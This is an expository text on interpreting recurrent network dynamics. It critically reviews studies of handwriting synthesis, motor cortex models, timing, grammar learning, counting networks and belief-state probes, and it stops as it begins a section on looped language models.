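Researchers often plot the flow over the plane of two principal components, with an arrow at each point to show where the state goes next, but those two coordinates may not determine the arrow. In a rank-two network without input, two coordinates determine it exactly if they are κ₁ and κ₂. In most other networks, the next step also depends on coordinates that the plot omits. Suppose that a third coordinate never exceeds 0.01 in size but affects the change in the first with a weight of 10. PCA would discard the third coordinate because it varies so little, yet it can shift the tip of an arrow by up to 0.1 in either direction. An arrow calculated with the omitted coordinates at their averages shows the flow for a state that the network may never occupy. To find out how much this matters, a researcher can take visited states that lie close together on the plot,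 update each in the full state space, and measure how widely the next positions spread.

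## Handwriting, movement and timing

A network that writes, moves an arm or taps a rhythm has to keep its state changing until the sequence ends. There are at least four ways to do this, which can look alike in a plot but differ in how the network responds to a disturbance.

### Four ways to generate a sequence

In a limit cycle, such as the one in Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator, the network's state repeats the same loop, so successive laps overlap when plotted. The state returns to the loop if pushed off it, but a push along the loop isn't corrected and leaves the network running early or late. A loop in a plot doesn't guarantee this behaviour. *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* describes "quasi-limit-cycles" in 64-unit networks whose agents had lost the plume. Such an agent's movements change what it senses, so the loop may depend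 partly on feedback from its surroundings.

A stable transient path has a beginning and an end. Nearby states converge on it as they travel, so runs from slightly different starting points form a narrowing bundle of open curves. Not every transient does this. Near a stable fixed point, the dynamics are almost linear, so the gap between two runs follows the same equation as the runs themselves and may shrink only as fast as the movement dies away.

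In a chain, each unit or small group is active briefly and then excites the next. If 100 units take turns, one per step, every state is equally far from every other. The covariance matrix then has 99 equal eigenvalues, and the first two components hold only 2% of the variance. If the activity of neighbouring units overlaps, the PCA plot shows a smooth curve instead, which can close into a loop, as a later section explains. PCA can't identify a chain, because the plot would look the same if each burst of activity were spread over many units. Researchers have to look at the individual units, and even brief bursts don't prove that the units excite one another in turn. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, optimised thousands of networks on one memory task and found four mechanisms. In one common mechanism, the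 state moved along a slow surface, and this motion made units active for only part of the memory period.

The last way a network can generate a sequence is by jumping between stable states. Its state rests at one stable point until input or noise moves it into the basin of another, or a slower process removes the current point. A plot of the states shows clusters with few points between them, unless smoothing has filled the gaps. Real networks may combine jumps with transients. Nachstedt and Tetzlaff (2017), in *Working Memory Requires a Combination of Transient and Attractor-Dominated Dynamics*, found that when inputs arrived at unreliable times, the error rate was low only if the network used transients to process information and attractors to store it.

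| Way to generate the sequence | Typical projected path | Effect of a brief push |
|---|---|---|
| Limit cycle | Closed loop with laps that coincide | The state returns to the loop, possibly early or late |
| Stable transient path | Bundle of open curves that narrows | The state rejoins the path, possibly early or late |
| Chain of active units | Smooth curve that needs many components | Activating a later group makes the sequence skip ahead |
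| Jumps between stable states | Clusters joined by fast crossings | A small push fades, and a large one causes a jump |

### Handwriting

Charbonneau and Shouno (2018), in *Neural Trajectory Analysis of Recurrent Neural Network In Handwriting Synthesis*, studied a network that turns typed text into handwriting. The design, which Alex Graves published in 2013, has three stacked recurrent layers of 400 LSTM units each. At every step, all three layers receive the latest pen state and information about the text from an attention module, which selects the part to write next. A final stage turns the layers' activity into probabilities for the next pen state. The network randomly samples a state from these probabilities and receives it as input at the next step.

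Researchers prime the network to imitate a particular writer by first feeding it a real sequence of that person's pen movements with the matching text. The network then writes new text in the same style. Charbonneau and Shouno used priming sequences from four writers, plus a fifth condition without priming. In each condition, the network wrote three texts that were absent from its training data, eight times each with different random seeds, for a total of 120 runs.

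For each layer, they fitted one model to all 120 runs using Gaussian-process factor analysis, which smooths the paths as it reduces their dimensions. Paths therefore share axes within a layer but not between layers. They first applied a median filter three steps wide, because moments when many units became active together made the fit impossible. This filter removes spikes that last only one step. In Graves's design, the pen input marks the end of a stroke for a single step, so the filter may have removed some of the network's response to lifting the pen.

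Charbonneau and Shouno compared the paths from different conditions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence was larger between writing styles than within a style. This difference was clearest in layer two, but it was also statistically significant in the other two layers (p < 0.001). They conclude that the network encodes styles in different subspaces and that layer two is important for maintaining a style.

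The separation between styles is convincing, but it doesn't show that they use different subspaces. If two Gaussian clouds of states have the same standard deviation σ in every direction and their centres are a distance d apart, the divergence between them is d²/2σ². At d = 4σ it is 8, even if both clouds lie in the same plane. To show that two styles use different subspaces, a researcher would have to fit axes to each style separately and compare their directions. The p-value also needs some caution. If each combination of priming and text supplies one distribution, each of the 15 distributions enters 14 comparisons, so the comparisons aren't independent.

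The separation also doesn't show where the network stores the style. Large, slanted letters need different pen movements from small, upright ones, and every layer receives those movements as input, so layer two's states could differ between styles only because its input does. Style could also persist partly because each stroke is fed back into the network and makes a similar stroke more likely. A researcher could test the role of layer two by replacing its state halfway through a line with a state from a run in another style. If layer two maintains the style, the handwriting should change.

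Charbonneau and Shouno isolated the parts of the paths where the network wrote "a" or "h", using the 24 runs in each style. In layers one and three, the two letters produced different motions within each style's region. The evidence is a plot of these two letters, without a statistical test. The attention module also passes different information to the layers for each letter, so the difference shows that layers one and three respond to the character, but not that their recurrent connections generate its shape.

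The study did not intervene or search for fixed points, so its paths can't show whether the network writes a letter by following a stable transient path or in some other way. The text supplies the order of the letters, and the random draws alter every pen movement, so a researcher would have to hold both constant to see what the network does by itself.

### Muscle activity from a decaying rotation

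In studies of movement, researchers have compared networks' internal dynamics with brain recordings. Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, recorded from the arm muscles and motor cortex of two monkeys as they made 27 kinds of reach. They trained networks of 300 units to reproduce the muscle activity. During preparation, each network received six constant inputs that specified the reach, along with a "hold" signal. All the inputs stopped when the movement was due, so the network had to produce the changing muscle commands without input. The researchers did not train the networks to match cortical activity, although they derived the six inputs from the monkeys' cortical activity before movement.

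Two networks were trained for each monkey, one with penalties on large weights, high activity and complicated dynamics, and one without. Both reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with an error of 7% for one monkey and 3% for the other. The reason to prefer one network as a model of the cortex therefore came from their internal activity rather than their outputs. The comparison for the first monkey used jPCA, which fits rotations to the path of the population's activity.

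| | Motor cortex | Network with penalties | Network without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the rotation-only fit | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Rotation frequencies (Hz) | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Variance in the three planes | 45% | 50% | 41% |

The researchers could also examine the network's mechanism directly. When the hold signal ended, the network with penalties had a single fixed point. Its state started far from this point, moved towards it and rotated around it. The rotation had the same direction for all 27 reaches, but its size and starting phase varied. The eigenvalues at the fixed point showed that most patterns of activity faded quickly. The few that lasted longer included at least three oscillations, with time constants between about 100 and 400 milliseconds. The network without penalties had a very large number of approximate fixed points instead.

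The simpler solution, which Sussillo and colleagues call a low-dimensional oscillator, is a decaying rotation rather than a limit cycle. One turn at 2.4 Hz takes about 420 milliseconds. Even with a time constant of 400 milliseconds, the rotation would shrink to about 35% of its size in that time. jPCA leaves out this decay by design, but its frequencies and planes agreed closely with those the researchers calculated from the network's weights.

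The researchers used canonical correlation analysis to compare the populations without assuming rotation. This method finds a weighted sum of the neurons and a weighted sum of the network's units that match as closely as possible, then finds further pairs. Over the first ten pairs, the average correlation was 0.74 for the network with penalties. It was between 0.49 and 0.59 for four alternatives: the network without penalties, an untrained network with the same inputs, and two models whose units encoded features of the hand's movement. A correlation of about 0.5 is therefore little evidence of similarity here, and what matters is how far the network with penalties exceeds the alternatives. The method also gives no extra weight to patterns that account for more of the activity.

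In a second set of networks, the researchers tracked the resemblance to the cortex during training. The error in the muscle activity fell quickly and then rose very slightly, but the resemblance kept growing as the penalties further simplified the dynamics, so better muscle output can't explain the later improvement. The simpler network was also much less sensitive to noise in its inputs and to changes in its connections, which suggests why a brain might use a similar solution.

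The penalties favoured simple dynamics, so the simplicity is partly the researchers' choice. But the penalties didn't specify a rotation or its frequencies, so the match in those respects supports the idea that the cortex generates movement patterns through similar dynamics. It doesn't show that the cortex does so alone, and Sussillo and colleagues leave open how much of the circuit lies elsewhere, including in sensory feedback.

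A related experiment varied the speed of movement. Saxena, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, trained monkeys to cycle at different speeds and trained networks to generate the recorded muscle activity. The networks' solutions had low trajectory tangling. Tangling is high when similar states lead to very different motion, and one way to measure it for two moments t and t′ is

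|ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)|² / |x(t) − x(t′)|²

In the three-unit figure of eight described earlier, this ratio is 25 for the two states that seem to meet at the crossing. Increasing the third unit's swing from 0.2 to 1 would lower the ratio to 1 without changing the plot of the first two units. A small disturbance could then no longer easily push the state from one branch to the other. An activity pattern that contributes almost nothing to the output can therefore make the sequence more reliable.

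Muscle activity doesn't have to meet this requirement, because the muscles don't generate their own next commands. Consistent with this, Saxena and colleagues report that population paths in the cortex were organised like those in the networks, not those in the muscles. This is stronger evidence than a match at one speed, because the model also had to predict how the paths would be arranged relative to one another.

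### Joining movements together

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2022), in *See and Copy*, trained a model with a simulated arm to copy drawings of one or two straight segments. One recurrent network encodes each segment, and another, with 1,024 units, produces the muscle commands. A separate scheduler links the movements by passing the code for the next segment to the motor network seven steps before the current segment ends. The trained model could draw figures with many more segments than those it was trained on.

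The motor network has to prepare one segment while it finishes another. Duan and colleagues applied PCA separately to preparation and execution. Four components captured 97.7% of the activity during preparation, four captured 96.7% during execution, and the two sets of directions were largely perpendicular. Claims about different subspaces need this kind of comparison between separately fitted axes. The researchers attribute the separation to the overlap between segments. Comparing this network with one trained without the overlap could test that explanation.

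In another test, the model drew only the second segment of a two-segment movement. In the full movement, activity from the first segment had not yet died away when the second began, but the network's state quickly converged on the path it followed when drawing the second segment alone. This looks like a stable transient path that the network can reuse. However, the network received the same code in both cases, along with feedback from the arm, so the shared path could come partly from shared input.

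Without arm feedback, the model still drew roughly the right shape when it traced a diamond repeatedly, but the drawing drifted away from its target. The segment codes and recurrent connections were therefore enough to produce the shape, and the feedback mainly corrected the position. The scheduler still set the order and timing of the segments.

### Returning to a stored path

In *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Goudar and Buonomano (2017) tested whether transient paths can be made stable by training a network to turn spoken digits into handwritten ones. They began with a random network whose strong connections made it chaotic, so small differences between states grew quickly. They played it one recording of each digit and stored the path that its state followed. They then adjusted the recurrent weights so that the network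 would follow the stored path for other recordings of the same digit, from random starting states and in the presence of noise. Finally, they trained the readout to turn each path into pen movements.

A network of 4,000 units trained in this way transcribed 98.7% of 410 new recordings correctly, as judged by an image classifier. An untrained recurrent network with a trained readout scored 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training the recurrent weights only for the writing period gave 71%. The network therefore needed stable paths during the recording as well as during writing, because the writing path starts where the listening path ends.

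Goudar and Buonomano tested stability directly by disturbing a network of 2,100 units with a 25-millisecond pulse a tenth of the way through the writing period. The pen strayed and then rejoined the intended stroke. Stronger pulses reduced accuracy gradually. The network had no other input then, and the researchers had switched off the background noise, so its recurrent connections must have corrected the deviation. The neural trajectories for one digit also formed a narrow tube in a PCA plot and were close together in the full state space.

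A network can return to its path after a disturbance and still be early or late. If a pulse moves the state forward along the path, the network finishes early because it has no external clock to correct its timing. Random timing errors of this kind accumulate. If every step added an independent error, the variance would grow in proportion to time t, and the standard deviation in proportion to √t. If the errors remain correlated, the standard deviation can grow in proportion to t.

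### The same sequence at different speeds

People recognise a word whether a speaker says it quickly or slowly. Goudar and Buonomano trained networks on recordings at 0.7, 1 and 1.4 times their original duration, then tested them on recordings from half to twice the original duration. The trained networks followed similar paths over the whole range. This result applies to the listening period, when the input drives the state. During the writing period, the target path and its speed were always the same.

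The paths for fast and slow speech ran side by side, and those for slower speech were longer. We can see how this can preserve timing by treating a short stretch of path as part of a circle with radius r. A state with linear speed v then has an angular speed of v/r. To take twice as long over the same angle, the network could halve v, double r, or divide v by √2 and multiply r by √2. The networks combined lower speed with a larger radius.

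The longer paths arise because the network accumulates its input. If the input is cos(ωt), its integral is sin(ωt)/ω, so an input at half the frequency produces an excursion twice as large. The paths should therefore not be expected to overlap. Goudar and Buonomano made the arrangement visible by plotting only 100 milliseconds, over which the plotted components captured more than 90% of the variance.

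Producing a sequence at several speeds is a separate problem. In *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves*, Hardy, Goudar and colleagues (2018) trained networks in a similar way to follow a four-second path, with a readout that produced five unevenly spaced taps. A constant input was meant to set the speed, but networks trained at one speed could only vary it between about 0.9 and 1.15 times the original. Networks trained at both half and double speed could accurately produce the speeds in between, a fourfold range. The researchers trained the readout only at double speed, so the taps at other speeds must reflect changes in the recurrent activity.

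The networks' timing errors grew almost linearly with time, as people's do, which psychologists call Weber's law. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to recurrent connections that amplify noise and keep errors correlated. Less obviously, the networks also predict that a tap at a given absolute time, say two seconds after the start, should be more precise in a fast version of the pattern than in a slow one. When 25 people tapped a pattern at five speeds, their timing was indeed more precise at faster speeds. The effect persisted when 14 of them practised the fastest and slowest versions for eight more days.

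The successful new prediction is good evidence for the general account that recurrent dynamics keep time. Networks trained with two other methods showed the same effect at the speeds they had learned, so the result doesn't show that timing depends on paths stabilised by this training method. Faster patterns also divide time into shorter intervals, which is known to help people keep time. This could contribute to the effect in people, but it can't explain the effect in the networks, because their internal dynamics don't depend on the taps.

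### Timing with few dimensions

Stabilised chaotic paths visit new parts of state space at every moment, which makes them good clocks. Cueva, Saez and colleagues (2020), in *Low-dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*, asked whether monkeys' brains keep time in this way. They analysed recordings from four tasks in which a monkey had to wait for at least a second with no change in sensory input. Only two required the monkey to judge or reproduce a duration.

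The researchers trained classifiers to decode elapsed time from the neurons' activity and tested them on held-out trials. Time was easier to decode when the monkey needed it for the task. They also measured how many dimensions the path had covered up to each moment. This number rose quickly for about half a second and then levelled off or grew very slowly. In a random network stabilised with the method behind Goudar and Buonomano's model, it kept rising steadily. Cueva and colleagues call this a reservoir network, although its recurrent connections were trained, unlike those of the reservoir in Goudar and Buonomano's comparison.

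Most of the timing information lay in ramps, meaning steady rises or falls in firing rate. When the researchers subtracted each neuron's average linear trend, the classifiers barely beat chance. The same happened in artificial networks trained on the tasks with backpropagation, which adjusts all the weights to reduce the error in the output. The classifiers could still read time accurately from the stabilised random network after the same subtraction. The recordings therefore differ from that network in both their dimension count and their reliance on ramps.

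Ramping activity moves the population state along a straight line, however many neurons take part. If the state travels one unit per second and noise shifts it by 0.1 units, the uncertainty in time is about 100 milliseconds. This clock is less precise than one whose states are all far apart, but it interferes less with reading out memories. Because the path leaves most directions unchanged, a readout trained to identify a remembered stimulus at one moment can still work a second later, whereas on a high-dimensional path it may fail at the next moment.

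Cueva and colleagues studied periods of waiting, when the brain had no complicated movement to produce. Their result counts against stabilised chaos as a general account of timing, but it doesn't rule out complex transient paths as a way to generate patterns with many turns, such as handwriting. A linear readout of a straight ramp is itself a ramp, so it can signal when to act but can't produce the curves of a digit.

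In one task, monkeys had to remember the frequency of a vibration until a second vibration arrived. An artificial network trained only to compare the two frequencies held the first at a fixed point, and its activity carried no timing information after an initial transient. When the researchers also trained the network to predict when the second vibration would arrive, its state kept moving, as the monkeys' neural activity did. The monkeys may therefore have been anticipating the second vibration even though the task didn't require it.

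In another task, a stimulus led to a reward in one context but not in the other. Both the recordings and the network showed signs of fixed points before the stimulus. The network stored the context by staying at one of two such points between trials, then followed a transient path away from it when a stimulus arrived. In a PCA plot, the states formed a cluster for each context before the paths spread out.

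Networks can also solve the same timing task in different ways. Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, trained sets of ten 100-unit networks to report decisions after learned delays. Some networks oscillated while others ramped or decayed, but they performed about equally well. Plotting the projected path of one network would reveal little about the alternatives. The ramps in the monkeys' recordings are also more informative given this result, because networks can keep time without ramping.

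Jarne and colleagues also found that the paths lined up with the readout weights only near the moment of decision. Training encouraged this by penalising any output before the response was due. A network can satisfy that penalty by moving its state in directions that don't affect the output, so the late alignment would be stronger evidence of how networks keep time if it also appeared without the penalty.

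## Words, counting and grammars

A network that reads text receives one symbol at each step, and each symbol moves the hidden state in its own way, so the trajectory is a series of jumps. In the sentiment networks described earlier, most words barely moved the state, but a network that predicts the next word must respond to nearly all of them.

Prediction also constrains where the jumps can land. The hidden state is all the network carries forward, so if two openings of a sentence allow different continuations, the network needs different states after them. It may also reach different states after openings that allow exactly the same continuations, because the task doesn't require those states to match.

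### Sentences as paths

The best-known trajectories of this kind come from *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991). Elman trained a network with 70 hidden units, and the same feedback as in his 1990 study, to predict the next word. Each of the 23 vocabulary items had its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that "boy" and "boys" are related or that "chases" is a verb.

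The sentences came from an artificial grammar in which verbs had to agree with their subjects in number. "Chase" and "feed" needed an object, "see" and "hear" could take one, and "walk" and "live" could not. Nouns could have relative clauses, which could contain further relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear".

In pilot work, the network failed to learn when trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it on four sets of 10,000 sentences in turn, raising the share with relative clauses from zero to 25%, 50% and then 75%. On new sentences, its outputs came close to the true probabilities of the next word. The error was 0.177, compared with 12.45 before training and 1.92 for activating all the outputs equally. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a verb, although in a simple sentence a noun must follow "chases".

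To see how the network did this, Elman froze the weights, ran the training sentences through the network and applied PCA to the hidden states. He then plotted a few chosen sentences along the resulting axes.

The second component encoded the number of the main subject. The paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" separated at the first word, stayed apart through the relative clause and came together after the main verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered. Both sentences contain the words "who boys chase", so the gap during those words must come from the network's memory of the first noun.

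Components 1 and 3 separated the three types of verb, and also separated subject nouns from object nouns. In the plane of components 1 and 11, a main clause followed a characteristic path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause followed a path of roughly the same shape, shifted left and slightly down, and its position depended on which noun it described. A relative clause inside another one was shifted again.

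The shift recorded how deeply the current clause was embedded, but the record degraded after about three levels. This did more harm to sentences with a clause in the middle, where the network still had to match a verb to an earlier subject. The network used different states for each relative clause even in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", where it could have reused the same states because no earlier subject still needed a verb.

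### Choosing the eleventh component

The eleventh component can hold at most one-eleventh of the variance, about 9%, because each of the ten before it holds at least as much. That small share is not an objection by itself, because the current word changes at every step and can easily dominate the variance, while the depth of embedding changes less often. The order can also be quite different in another network. Asabuki, Hiratani and Fukai (2018), in *Interactive reservoir computing for chunking information streams*, trained pairs of 300-unit networks to detect recurring groups of letters, and the first component alone resembled the output. In their design the output feeds back to every unit, which probably helps make the output's direction prominent.

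The more serious problem is that Elman chose the component after looking at the paths. With 70 components, there are 2,415 pairs to plot. Suppose a component has nothing to do with embedding, and the subject, verb and object of a relative clause are each equally likely to fall on either side of their main-clause counterparts. All three would then shift the same way with probability ¼, so about 17 of 70 such components would show a consistent shift in any one sentence.

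Elman found the pattern in all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes coincidence much less likely. A stricter test would choose the component using some sentences and measure the shift in other sentences with different words. It would also check whether other components encode depth.

Elman warned that PCA is linear, while later stages of the network may combine the components nonlinearly. For example, suppose two components each take the values 1 and −1, and the subject is plural whenever their product is positive. Each component alone would then look the same for singular and plural subjects, although together they would determine the subject's number. Four years later, Elman and Janet Wiles wrote that the 1991 analysis was "suggestive at best" and set out to find the mechanism in a simpler task. It helps to look first at a grammar that needs only a few states.

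### Clusters and grammar nodes

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained the same type of network on a grammar that consists of a few nodes joined by arrows. Each arrow carries one of five letters, and a string is the list of letters along a route from start to end. Every letter appears on two arrows, so it is impossible to tell from the latest letter alone which node the string has reached.

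A network with three hidden units learned the grammar from 60,000 random strings. The researchers counted a string as accepted if the network gave every successive letter an activation above 0.3. The network accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings. Among 130,000 strings of random letters, it accepted the 260 that happened to be grammatical and rejected the rest.

The researchers measured the distances between states in the full state space, without projecting them, and grouped the nearest ones together. The clusters matched the nodes of the grammar, whichever letter the network had just read. This method avoids having to choose axes, but a tree of clusters shows little about how the state moves between clusters, which is why Elman preferred trajectories.

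With 15 hidden units, the network still recognised the grammar perfectly, but its clusters matched the grammar's nodes less closely. Three of the nodes split into separate clusters, depending on which arrow had led to them. The number of clusters therefore doesn't show how many states a task requires.

Merging two nodes does more damage than splitting one. Two nodes of this grammar allow X or S as the next letter, but S leads back to the same node from one and ends the string from the other. Some networks with three hidden units gave both nodes almost the same state, so the state no longer identified the position in the grammar. A network can give correct probabilities for the next letter without separating such nodes. To separate them, it must also preserve the information needed to predict later letters.

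A network's state can record how far into a string it is, as well as which node of the grammar it has reached. In another experiment, a 15-unit network was trained on 21 strings of at most eight letters. After TSSXXV, it predicted P and V about equally, with activations of 0.54 and 0.48. After TSSSXXV, which reaches the same node, the activations were 0.02 for P and 0.97 for V, because a P would have led to a string of nine letters. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call these networks "graded state machines" because small differences between states within a cluster can affect the predictions.

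### Counting by shrinking and stretching

No finite set of nodes can handle strings of n a's followed by n b's if n has no limit. A different number of b's must follow each number of a's, so every n needs its own state. A continuous state space can contain all of these states, at least in principle.

One number x is almost enough. Let it start at 1, halve it for every a and double it for every b. For n = 3, this gives

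| Symbol read | Start | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |

After n of each symbol, x is back at 1. A readout that predicts the end of the string when x rises above 0.75 is correct for every n. Zero is a fixed point of both updates, but it attracts x under a and repels it under b.

In the table, x is ¼ after both "aa" and "aaab". Another a can follow "aa" but not "aaab", so the network needs a second coordinate to record which symbol came last. A plot of x alone would show the path retracing itself. After both "aaaab" and "aaaaabb", x is ⅛, and both strings need three more b's. Once the b's have begun, the state records how many b's remain, not how many a's came before.

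Finite precision limits n. If the network can store x only in multiples of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, ten a's reduce x to the smallest value above zero. An eleventh a halves x again, and rounding down makes it zero. Doubling zero has no effect, so the network never predicts the end. Each additional a requires another binary digit.

Noise can impose a tighter limit. An error of δ after the last a doubles with every b and reaches 2ⁿδ by the end of the string. The final x stays above 0.75 only if this error is below 0.25. If δ is 0.001, the network can count reliably to 7, and reducing δ to 0.0001 raises the limit only to 11.

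Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman found in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (1999) that ordinary training can produce counters of this kind. An earlier report on the task, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), describes four networks with two hidden units each. Each symbol has its own fixed point. The rates below are the largest eigenvalues at these points, and the last column is their product.

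| Largest n handled | Rate under a | Rate under b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

In the two networks that counted furthest, the product of the two rates is close to 1, as it is for ½ and 2. The network that reached 16 had trained only on strings up to n = 11. The network that reached 8 used a more obvious method, with one unit falling steadily during the a's and the other during the b's, but the two units' steps didn't match. Given nine a's, it predicted the end of the string after the eighth b. It had no repelling point, so its rate under b comes from the state that moved least. Four networks are a small sample, but the rates explain how the successful ones work and distinguish them from the others.

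Matching rates aren't enough, because the fixed points for a and b lie in different places. The first b has to move the state from one to the other without losing the small displacement that holds the count. The fixed point for b is a saddle. The report's other condition is that the attracting point for a should lie on the line along which states approach this saddle. A state exactly at the attracting point would then be drawn towards the saddle, while a displacement off the line would grow with each b.

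Because the rates are negative, the state switches sides at every step, which makes the end of a string easier to detect. In the one-dimensional version with factors of −½ and −2, x goes through −½, ¼, −⅛, ¼, −½ and 1 for n = 3. The last three values are the same for any n above 1, so the readout has to distinguish 1 from ¼, rather than from ½ as it would with positive factors. If the expansion is 5% too strong, with a magnitude of 2.1, and the threshold is 0.75, the network ends strings too early from n = 10 onwards with positive factors, but only from n = 25 with negative ones.

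Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, expected one unit's activity to rise or fall steadily with the number of a's, but instead found these oscillations, which they compare to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. The networks had difficulty learning this solution and could lose it with further training. After two million training inputs, one of 20 networks had generalised to n = 18, but after three million none succeeded beyond n = 11. Slightly adjusting one network's recurrent weights by hand extended its range to n = 85. This suggests that training had not matched the rates closely enough, and that the computer's numerical precision was not yet the limit.

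The one-dimensional version can also handle strings in which a's and b's act as opening and closing brackets, because the order of the factors doesn't affect their product. The network that reached 16 correctly predicted the end of "aabaabbb" without training on such strings. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extends the approach to tasks in which networks also copy and store counts.

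An LSTM can keep the states for different counts apart, because its memory can add a fixed amount for each opening bracket and subtract it for each closing one. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), LSTMs with a single hidden unit handled one kind of bracket perfectly, even in sequences far longer than those in training. With two kinds, every recurrent model in the study failed. Counting isn't enough for two kinds, because "([" and "[(" contain the same brackets but must be closed in different orders.

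### Beliefs about a hidden process

In the grammar of nodes and arrows, the letters so far determine the node. Often the past leaves some doubt, and the best a predictor can do is to assign a probability to each possibility. Researchers study this case with hidden Markov models, processes that move at random among hidden states and emit tokens as they go. The belief state η lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. After token x, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) sets out, it becomes

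η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of moving from any hidden state to any other while emitting x. The vector **1** contains only ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x.

Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, the first landing heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and switches coins with probability 0.1 after each toss. An observer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the next toss uses the first coin. After heads, the belief rises to 0.74. A second heads raises it to 0.84, and a tails then lowers it to 0.55. Over a long run of heads, it levels off at 0.87 because a switch is always possible. Each symbol has its own update and its own attracting point, much as in the counting networks.

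With two hidden states, all beliefs lie on a line segment. With three, they lie in a triangle, and with more, in a higher-dimensional equivalent called a simplex. Within this shape, the beliefs that a process can produce form a pattern called the belief-state geometry. Recent studies test whether a linear map can recover this pattern from a network's activity.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) gives a reason to expect this information in a recurrent network. To predict every token in a sequence as well as possible, the network must keep in its hidden state everything about the past that helps predict the entire future. For example, if it merged the two nodes that allow the same next letters, it would predict the next letter equally well but make errors later.

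This argument doesn't establish what form the information takes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) writes the probability of any continuation as a linear function of the belief held when the continuation begins, so a linear code would be convenient, but it isn't necessary. The 2024 paper describes a network with hand-chosen weights that solves one of these tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. It therefore took experiments to show that trained transformers, the design behind most large language models, do represent them linearly.

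The 2024 paper reports that later work found the same geometry in recurrent networks. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the linear form as "universally found" in various networks, including recurrent ones. Given the hand-built exception, that claim can only apply to networks trained on the processes that researchers have tried.

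*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compared 60 recurrent networks trained on walks over a grid, including LSTMs and gated recurrent units with one or two layers and 16 to 256 hidden units. Their hidden states had very similar geometry by a measure that ignores rotations of state space. The comparison used activity averaged within each state of the walk, which removes differences due to the route taken, such as those that split the clusters in the 15-unit network. Individual trajectories may therefore vary more than this result suggests.

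A belief describes what a predictor should know, but it doesn't explain how a network generates a random sequence by itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the statistics of hidden Markov models, then analysed the networks' dynamics. Hidden Markov models jump between discrete states, while the networks have continuous state spaces. Even so, networks trained on fully connected, cyclic and chain-like models all reused the same dynamical pattern as a building block.

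### Fitting a projection to a target

To look for beliefs, researchers fit a linear probe. They calculate the correct belief η(t) at each step and choose a matrix A and an offset b that minimise

Σₜ |A h(t) + b − η(t)|²

PCA chooses its axes from the hidden states alone, whereas a probe is also fitted to the answer the researcher hopes to find. The probe can pick out a direction that holds 0.1% of the variance and stretch it to fill the plot. Distances in the plot then represent differences in belief, not in activity, and a large triangle may be tiny in state space. Reporting how much of the variance lies along the probe's directions is therefore useful.

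Like the readout axes for choices described earlier, a probe can fit noise, so researchers have to test it on new sequences. Short sequences recur often in small processes, so the test set should also exclude contexts used to fit the probe.

Even a probe that recovers beliefs perfectly on new sequences may have found only what the network needs for its next output. In the coin example, the probability of heads on the next toss is p = 0.2 + 0.6η, where η is now the probability of the first coin, so the belief is a rescaled version of the prediction. In general, a matrix M converts beliefs into next-token probabilities. If its columns are linearly independent, the conversion can be reversed, and a successful probe can't distinguish a code for beliefs from a code for next-token probabilities.

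A better test uses states of the generating process that give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones, like the two grammar nodes that both allow X or S. Next-letter probabilities alone cannot distinguish those nodes. If a probe on the network's hidden state can distinguish them in new strings, the network holds information beyond its immediate prediction.

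The same probe should also be fitted to an untrained network, because the belief about the coins depends mostly on the last few tosses, and random recurrent connections can retain recent inputs. Only the trained network's improvement over this baseline is evidence that it learned to represent the belief.

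## Language models that apply the same layers repeatedly

The networks in the previous section update their state once per symbol. A looped model runs the same block of layers repeatedly, so it updates its hidden state many times before it produces each token. The hidden state therefore follows a trajectory even between tokens, and the tools built for small recurrent networks apply to language models with billions of weights.

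### Recurrence in depth

An ordinary transformer passes each token's hidden state through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. The states form a series, but no single repeated rule produces it. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a language model, now known as Huginn-0125, in which one rule does. Two layers, the prelude, turn the text into an embedded input e. A block R of four layers then updates the state s repeatedly. Two final layers, the coda C, turn the last state into probabilities for the next token:

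s₀ = random starting values

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r)

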